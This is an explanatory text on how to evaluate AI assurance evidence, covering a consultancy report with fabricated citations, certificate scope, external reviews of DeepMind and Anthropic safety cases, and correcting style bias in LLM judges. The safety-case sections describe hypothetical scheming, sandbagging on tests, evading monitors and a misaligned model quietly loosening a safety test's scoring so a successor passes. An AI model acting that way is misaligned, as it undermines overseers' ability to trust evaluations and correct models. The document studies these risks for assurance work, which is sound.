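A respected firm can also put its name to work it has not properly checked. In 2025, Deloitte Australia reviewed the IT system and rules that the Australian government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government's web page describes this review, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), as independent.

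Deloitte's report cited academic work that does not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 fee. A corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes, and the department published further corrections in February 2026.

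Anyone could have found these errors by looking up the references, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report anyway. Correspondence it later released includes an enquiry from a journalist, whom a welfare academic had contacted about the errors. One of the questioned references was to a book and gave page numbers. Page numbers make it look as though someone has opened the source, but a language model can invent them as easily as a title.

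In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Those processes are the main reason to trust a large firm's report more than an anonymous one. Readers can no longer accept the report's findings about the IT system just because Deloitte made them, although the false references don't prove those findings wrong. The case shows that a client should ask who checked a particular report, not just whether the firm normally checks its work, though a single case can't show how often such failures happen.

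### What a certificate covers

A reader can draw a conclusion that a certificate doesn't cover, even if the certificate is genuine, recent and carefully issued. This mistake is easy to make with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

The standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies and procedures "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023). An organisation that follows it must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, plan how to deal with them, audit itself and correct problems. This work may well lead to safer products, but the certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy or safety of any one product.

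The certificate may not cover the whole organisation. Under the standard, each organisation decides the scope of its own management system and can limit it to one part of the business. A vendor's certificate might therefore cover its research department but not the team that built the product on sale.

A vendor that says it is "certified by ISO" is at best being careless, because ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies assess those certifiers. Certificates issued before July 2025 predate the additional rules that ISO (2025) published that month for certifiers that audit against the AI standard.

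Tests of a model create a similar problem. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The vendor built it on another company's language model and sends three documents:

| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has procedures for managing AI risks | Whether this tool writes accurate notes |
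| Developer's safety report on the model | The model did well in the developer's tests | How it performs with the vendor's instructions and the hospital's records |
| Letter from another hospital | Its doctors were satisfied | Whether anyone compared the notes with what patients said |

All three documents may be accurate, but none is a test of whether the tool leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A buyer could easily assume that such a thick file includes one. The developer could not have tested the tool, because the vendor had not yet built it. The vendor's auditors could have confirmed that a risk assessment existed without reading any notes.

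The hospital therefore needs its own evidence. With patients' permission, it could record 300 consultations across several departments and have doctors compare each recording with the tool's draft. Even if they found no dangerous errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or 20 dangerous notes a week at 2,000 consultations a week. The hospital might decide to test more, or to require doctors to confirm allergies and doses before signing each note. It would also need to repeat the test when the vendor changed the underlying model.

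The vendor's documents are still useful. The safety report might describe a known weakness, such as mistakes with numbers, that the hospital could test for. The certificate gives the hospital grounds to ask for the vendor's risk assessment of this particular tool, and the vendor's failure to produce one would be more informative than the certificate.

### Questions to ask of any signal

The same four questions apply to a citation, an endorsement, a certificate or a firm's name:

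| Question | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Who checked? | The person or body that did the work, whether they had the skill and access to do it, and who paid them |
| What could the check have found? | Whether it would have revealed the fault that matters here, and how many applicants fail |
| What did it cover? | The exact product, version and setting, or the part of the organisation |
| When? | The date of the check, and what has changed since |

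The reader should open a cited source and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. They can check a certificate by looking it up in the accreditation database or contacting the body that issued it, then reading its statement of scope. If every applicant passes, safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to have the certificate, so it is no evidence of safety. A high failure rate makes the certificate more informative only if applicants fail for reasons that matter to the reader.

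When nobody can answer these questions, the reader cannot estimate how often an unsafe system would carry the same signal, and should leave their odds that the system is safe roughly where they were.

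## Reviewing a developer's safety case from outside

An external reviewer usually starts with documents that the developer wrote. A system card describes how a model did in tests around the time of its release. In a risk report, the developer argues that its models pose an acceptable risk. A safety case divides this kind of argument into claims, each with its own evidence. This makes it easy to see what the developer claims and why, but it may also lead the reviewer to check only those claims without asking what is missing.

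Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. A reviewer could check the first six thoroughly and still miss a threat that fits none of them. To test the seventh, the reviewer has to look for threats the report leaves out.

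Safety cases in older industries have failed even with an independent adviser. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case for the fleet, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had missed the fire risk. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing it treated the job as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years' service. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had backed the work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short.

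### An argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Their argument has a simple structure:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
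2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The third statement follows from the first two, so the case depends on whether those are true and whether the terms keep the same meaning throughout.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little input from Google DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method meant to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

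The reviewers found the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, and they praised Google DeepMind for publishing the tests and some of the possible defeaters. But they concluded that the case fell well short of what a high-stakes deployment decision would need.

That is a demanding standard, and Google DeepMind may not have been trying to meet it. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a way to offset the developer's bias towards its own conclusion. Reviewers with that aim will find faults in most documents, so the number of faults they found doesn't measure how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

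### What each step of the review exposed

The reviewers began with the wording of the safety case. Google DeepMind never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The main claim was stronger in the diagram, where the model "could not" cause this harm, than in the abstract, where it was "almost certainly incapable" of it. The diagram's claim also covered severe harm of any kind, although the text was mostly about harm through scheming. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by Google DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

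Next, the reviewers needed to know what system the claim was about. Google DeepMind hadn't provided a model of the system, so they drew one with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the safety monitors and the people who review its work. The tests covered only the language model, but other components can supply abilities it lacks. For example, a prompt may include details of where the language model is running, and a memory store may keep what it learns from one session to the next. A model that shows little situational awareness in a test could therefore have much more in use.

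To check the logic, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, wrote down every defeater they could find, and then criticised each other's work. The weakest point was in the first premise, which relies on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. In it, Google DeepMind said that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy. The support for the other half of the premise was labelled "expert consensus", but the two sources cited backed only a weaker claim.

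The reviewers then searched for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a misaligned model would get the same access. But they count against the claim in the diagram, which the reviewers understood Google DeepMind to have deliberately made broad.

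For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in deployment. The reviewers didn't quantify this support, because the results overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. The two people who did this work found the process useful, but not its output.

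An argument can be valid and still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the two premises. The probability that both are true is then at least

1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 80%

and without other evidence the argument guarantees no more than that for its conclusion. For a harm that could kill more than 100 people, 80% is far too low.

The reviewers also worked out their own pathways by which an AI used inside the company could cause severe harm. In one, a misaligned model that helps to maintain safety tools slightly loosens the scoring of a safety test, and months later a more capable successor passes the weakened test. The first model wouldn't need exceptional stealth if AI systems were producing more code than people could review closely. In another, no model is misaligned, but staff gradually hand over work until they no longer understand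 the systems they are meant to control. The team rated the first pathway as having low to moderate plausibility and the second as highly plausible without strong oversight. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but a reviewer who thinks only about scheming could miss the second pathway.

Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. A counter-case can combine doubts that look minor when listed separately. The first is that the tests can't support the conclusion, because the situational awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and nothing ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The second is about the limits of human oversight. AI systems can work faster than people can check and repeat the same mistake in many places, and the people checking them get tired or come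 to trust them too much. The third is that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never rely on product testing alone and also require evidence about how the organisation works.

The first counter-case would rule out much more than this one document. Barrett and colleagues say that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision, so no safety case built only on such tests could pass, however well written.

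### What the first reading had already found

An appendix to the review suggests that the method was not responsible for all these findings. Before the structured work began, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems that the team later developed, and it was clear even then that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance found more problems.

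At the end of the project, the team returned to the notes and found some significant doubts that the six-week structured review had not developed further:

- The case dealt with whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
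- The authors called it an argument from inability, but their reliance on human oversight made it look like an argument from control.

The third of these bears directly on the first premise, so a reviewer should keep the notes from a first reading and recheck them before finishing.

The structured work turned vague doubts into specific objections that Google DeepMind could answer. But someone who only had to accept or reject the case might not have needed three months. The team say that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected it on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information.

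The comparison can't show how much the method added, because the same people did both readings and had studied the method in the week before the first. Bloomfield also helped devise Assurance 2.0, so this was not an independent trial. A fair test would train only one of two similar teams in the method, then give both the same safety case.

Practitioners seem to rely on much the same techniques. In *How Do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases. They most often used peer review, looking for defeaters, and checklists. The interviewees were wary of methods that express confidence as a number, which fits the experience of the two reviewers who weighed the evidence on Gemini. We can learn from interviews like these which methods people use, but not whether those methods catch errors.

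Barrett and colleagues also recommend that reviewers decide how harm could occur, how serious it would be and which parts of the argument are weakest before reading the developer's answers. Each reviewer should do this alone before the team discusses it, so that the team doesn't settle on the first idea mentioned.

### What private evidence changed

The team reviewing Gemini worked almost entirely from published documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to nonpublic evidence.

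For the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review of it and written answers, and let it interview staff. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its conclusions would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

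Private material mattered more in a February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

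METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer on the questionnaire was "<50% chance". Anthropic could therefore have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had put the probability at 40%. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

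Five employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. A careful reader could have learned this from the model's system card, but only private correspondence revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

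METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, and anyone who reads only the verdict will miss that rejection.

Reviews also change the documents under review. Between an earlier draft and the final version of the pilot review, METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. In the survey case, METR wrote a second version of its review that assumed Anthropic would correct the summary. In that version, METR dropped its criticism of how Anthropic presented the evidence but kept its objections to the survey itself. Fixing the report was clearly right, but later readers will see a tidier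 report based on the same weak survey. METR published both versions of its review, so those readers can at least find out what changed.

The clearest contrast between public and private wording comes from Anthropic's August 2026 report. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

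According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

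Both phrases describe 1.97 correctly, but because the threshold is two, readers of the first would think Anthropic may have reached it, while readers of the second would think it hasn't. That is a difference in presentation, but leaving out the statement that the true figure could plausibly exceed two changes the substance. Anthropic did give the public some warning, since SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

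METR published this review in November alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. That reading does not fit the evidence once the unreleased models are included.

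Most readers can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For the public, METR's verdict is therefore partly an institutional signal, though a fairly good one, because METR had relevant skills and unusual access.

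METR's reviews don't always involve that level of access. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. A developer could truthfully say that METR had reviewed either section.

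### Cost, independence and secrecy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. If reviewers stated the level of their audit, readers would know how much to rely on it. METR's pilot would not have reached the top level, because METR didn't think its procedures would hold up against a developer trying to game them.

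Deeper reviews take more staff time. The review of the Gemini case took about four person-months for one round of comments. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or more than six person-months. Developers release models faster than such reviews can be completed. Google DeepMind's case was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months, so a three-month review that began on publication day would have left one month to use the findings. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a quicker review is possible. Starting before the developer has finished the case would help, as would sending back an incomplete case early.

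Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both the survey review and the October review. It redacted nothing in either, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that they didn't change any of their conclusions. An unused veto can still matter, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be mild. Nothing in these reviews shows that this happened, and METR's criticism of the survey was not mild. METR wants to limit developers to redacting sensitive information. By November, Anthropic could redact METR's findings, but METR could say where it had done so and whether it mattered. METR took no payment for the November study, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The Gemini reviewers had fewer ties to the company they reviewed, but they saw much less.

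Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how a company trains its models can help competitors, including careless ones. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for this reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer says that further evidence exists, explains its role in the argument, and shows it to trusted reviewers. The November study partly does this by including a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

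Openness can also expose a developer to more criticism. Google DeepMind received a long public critique because it had published a more explicit argument than most companies do. If critics respond harshly to every gap, companies may publish less. Barrett and colleagues say they kept their criticism constructive partly for this reason.

### Testing whether polish matters

None of these reviews varied the presentation of a safety case while keeping its content the same. The reviewers found real gaps in well-presented documents, but we can't tell whether the presentation made those gaps harder or easier to see. It may have made them easier to see, because a missing definition is easier to notice in a numbered claim than in pages of loose prose. The Gemini reviewers said that the clear structure gave them a concrete argument to inspect.

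An experiment could test whether presentation changes how outside reviewers judge a safety case. The researcher would write two versions of a short safety case with the same claims and evidence, one with a clean diagram and confident prose, the other plain and a little clumsy. Both would contain the same planted faults. Some would be visible in the argument, such as a claim that its evidence doesn't support, and others would be omissions, such as a group of users the case never mentions. Each reviewer would receive one version at random, list their doubts and say whether they would approve the system.

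The two kinds of fault should be counted separately, because a single total could hide opposite effects. Good organisation might help reviewers find the weak claim but make them less likely to think of the missing users. Both versions should carry the same developer's name or none, because a famous name could also influence reviewers.

At four person-months each, 40 full reviews would take one person more than 13 years. A one-day exercise would need only 40 reviewer-days and would measure how polish affects a first reading. A longer trial with fewer people could then test whether a structured review removes that effect.

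## Correcting scores for style at the time of evaluation

When style sways a judge, an evaluator can correct for it without changing the model that wrote the replies. The evaluator can adjust the scores afterwards, give the judge a plainer version of each reply, or change how the judge works. Any of these corrections can also remove something that should have affected the score.

### Estimating what style contributes

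The usual statistical correction adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a judge compares replies from models A and B. The probability that A wins is then

*P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γz)*

Here *θ* is each model's strength, *z* is the standardized difference in length or formatting between the two replies, and *γ* measures how much that difference sways the judge. The evaluator fits the statistical model to all the comparisons, then sets *z* to zero to estimate how often A would win if the two replies had the same style.

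Suppose A wins 60% of the time, a log-odds of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. If A's replies are longer by *z* = 1.2 and the fitted *γ* is 0.25, length contributes 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 of that 0.405. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of *σ*(0.105), or about 53%, so most of A's lead came from length.

The evaluator can separate length from strength only if the difference in length varies. If A's replies were always longer than B's by the same amount, the results would fit equally well whether A was strong and the judge ignored length, or A was weak and the judge favoured longer replies. On a leaderboard, comparisons among other models help to estimate *γ*.

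### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark from 2023. In its later version, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark was easy to game. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible.

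Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression with terms for the model, the length of its answer and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term is

*φ* · tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The tanh function levels off, so an extra hundred words counts for less when the answer is already much longer. With the length term set to zero, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

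After the correction, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the rankings, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues suggest that some open models had been exploiting the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across at least 38 models, although a bootstrap test gave *p* = 0.07. The closer match suggests that length influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgements more than the voters'. It can't establish that the adjusted score measures only substance, because the voters may have favoured long answers too.

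A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting most answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the short answers' losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

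### Style control on the Arena

In August 2024, the group that ran Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controls for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, *z* is a normalised version of

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between replies of 500 and 520 (0.02).

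Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are measured in standard deviations, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long replies tend to contain more lists. An evaluator who controls for only one feature can easily attribute another feature's effect to it.

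The table shows how some models' ranks changed, both overall and on a set of harder prompts. Models could share a rank.

| Model | Overall | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Changes in rank can look larger than they are when many models have similar scores. Arena, as the site is now called, therefore also reports the range of ranks each model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores.

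Arena's ordinary ranking method now includes style control, as its *FAQ* explains, but not every leaderboard uses it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for search tools returned to the unadjusted model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. A coefficient estimated on ordinary chat may therefore be wrong for another task. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases unrelated to style. Some voters favoured the reply on the left, and in some comparisons models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

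### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. The score put it in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, though Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, admits to missing it at first.

The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. Its rank fell from second to fifth with style control. The released version later ranked 32nd.

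Style control therefore accounted for only a small part of the gap between the two versions. This comparison is rough, because many scores were close together and the two rankings may not have used the same settings. The rest of the gap could come from features of the experimental version that style control didn't measure, such as emojis and a warm tone, or from better answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to control for emojis and sentiment as well.

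Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer who wants an early leaderboard score to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it isn't. Developers can still test several variants privately first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises such private testing and selective reporting of the results, although LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's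 figures. Controlling for style doesn't help if a developer submits one model and sells another, so a buyer should check which version received the score.

### When adjustment removes real quality

Longer answers are sometimes longer because they contain something important. Suppose two models answer questions about medicines, and 40% of the questions call for a warning about a dangerous interaction. Model A gives the warning and model B leaves it out. The judge doesn't care about length at all. It prefers A 90% of the time when the warning is needed and 50% of the time otherwise, so A's win rate is

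0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%

Now suppose that A's answer is longer than B's by *z* = 1 when it includes the warning, and the same length otherwise. A regression on these comparisons alone gives *θ_A* − *θ_B* = 0 and *γ* = ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2, so the adjusted win rate at equal length is 50%. The adjustment removes A's whole advantage, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the judge had a strong length bias.

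The size of this error in practice depends on the method. Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate length coefficient for each model, as in the example, but their penalty on large coefficients would restore some of A's credit. The Arena estimates one coefficient for all models, and its 2024 value of 0.249 would lower A's 90% only to about 88%.

LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives a similar warning about sentiment, since positive replies may also be better.

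These tools were built to compare general preferences, and the error could be worse in safety tests. Refusals are usually short, while instructions for making a weapon are long. A judge that correctly prefers refusals would appear to be biased against length, and correcting for that "bias" would raise the scores of harmful replies. The adjustment also misses most of the additions that fooled automatic safety judges, because an apology or a false claim about a university course adds little length and no formatting. Even a perfect adjustment would only estimate which model people prefer at equal length, and both models could still be unsafe.

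Matched pairs are a safer way to estimate *γ*. The evaluator pads some replies without adding content, measures how much this changes the judge's choices, and subtracts only that effect. In the medicine example, padding would have no effect on the judge, so A would stay at 66%.

### Changing what the judge reads

Instead of adjusting the scores, an evaluator can remove some of the style before the judge sees it.

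Stripping the formatting is the simplest option. A short program can remove the markup for bold text, headings and bullet points, and treat every reply the same way. But layout sometimes carries meaning. A table of children's doses by age can turn into a string of numbers, and a Python program can behave differently without its indentation. Stripping also leaves length, tone and citations unchanged.

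A language model can rewrite every reply in one plain style. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, checked how well this preserves content. They built SciStyleBench, a set of 600 research ideas that a language model rewrote in up to 15 ways. Two annotators compared some of the rewrites with the originals. Of 40 plain rewrites, 95% kept the scientific substance (95% Wilson interval 83.5% to 98.6%), so as many as one in six rewrites might change it.

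In a safety test, small changes made by a rewriter can matter a lot. For example, it could shorten "This should be safe, but ask a pharmacist if you take warfarin" to "This is safe". A rewriter can also hide a dangerous error by correcting it. If a reply recommends 50 mg of a drug when the right dose is 5 mg, the rewriter might take the extra zero for a typo and remove it. This is a realistic worry because GPT-4o tends to fix typos without being asked.

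The evaluator could instead have a model list the claims in each reply and show the judge only the list. This works well for factual advice and long reports, because it removes most of the rhetoric and makes each claim easier to check. But a list can separate a claim from its conditions, so that "take two tablets unless you have liver disease" becomes "take two tablets". It can also lose the order of a procedure, or an encouraging tone that makes a reply about self-harm dangerous. Longer replies will still tend to produce longer lists.

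Before relying on any of these methods, the evaluator should have people label about 100 replies in both their original and simplified forms, without seeing the two together. Even if no labels change, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. It also helps to run the judge on both forms and have a person read every reply that gets two different verdicts. Some of those differences will come from style bias, and others from content lost in the simplification.

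### Separate scores and specific questions

Another approach is to leave the reply unchanged and ask the judge for separate content and style scores, so that it can record its assessment of the writing separately. This doesn't always keep style out of the content score. When Ji and colleagues changed only the style of a research idea, the judges' clarity scores moved the most, by an average of 1.185 points, which is reasonable if some versions were clearer. But their feasibility scores also moved, by 0.702 points, although rewording an experiment doesn't make it easier to carry out. Running the judge separately for each score may help, because it then can't see the style score when it scores content.

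Specific questions leave less room for a general impression to affect the score. For medical advice, the evaluator can ask whether the reply gives a dose, whether the dose is within the recommended range, and whether the reply mentions a listed interaction, rather than whether the advice is safe. The judge should quote the words that support each answer. "Is the tone responsible?" is a bad question because the judge may reward the style that the evaluator wants to exclude. The main risk is that a reply passes every question but does harm in a way the list doesn't cover. Even with detailed criteria, judges can favour their own output.

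The content-only grading prompt that worked well for GPT-4o-mini is a simpler version of the same idea. An evaluator can also combine any of these methods with a panel of judges.

### Asking the judge to check itself

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two ways of making a judge aware of its biases without training it. The first describes a particular bias in the prompt before the judge chooses between two answers. The second, which they call self-debiasing, lets the judge choose, asks it whether the bias affected its choice, and then has it decide again.

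The study tested seven biases with about 500 examples each. Three of these were biases towards fabricated citations, a confident tone and professional formatting. To test each of the three, the study used a language model to add that feature to a wrong answer and remove it from the right one. The table shows how often the strongest and weakest of the three judges chose the right answer, and includes an existing test of length bias.

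| Judge | Feature of the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt | Warned in advance | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fake citation | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident tone | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Fake citation | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
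| Gemma 4 26B | Confident tone | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

Self-debiasing improved the result in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which became slightly less consistent when the order of the answers changed. Warning the judge in advance worked better against fake citations but worsened all three judges' results on formatting by two to four answers in 500, a difference that could be due to chance.

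The explanations show why self-debiasing was weaker on citations. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 cases, of which self-debiasing corrected 28 and the advance warning 62. In its self-critique, the judge typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that its choice had been unbiased.

Yin and colleagues also tried an external critic, a smaller model trained to detect four of the seven biases. It did worse than the ordinary prompt in five of nine tests on the three new biases. It also made all three judges less consistent about order, even though it had been trained to detect order bias.

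A serious limitation of the three new tests is that the polished answer is always wrong, so a judge that always picked the plainer answer would score 100%. A warning could therefore improve the results by making the judge suspicious of polish, which would cause errors when the polished answer was right. An evaluator should include equal numbers of pairs where the polished answer is right and pairs where it is wrong. The main comparison also lacks a condition in which the judge reviews its answer without any mention of bias, so some of the benefit of self-debiasing may come from the extra thinking. The tests measure only correctness, so the methods still need testing on harmful replies.

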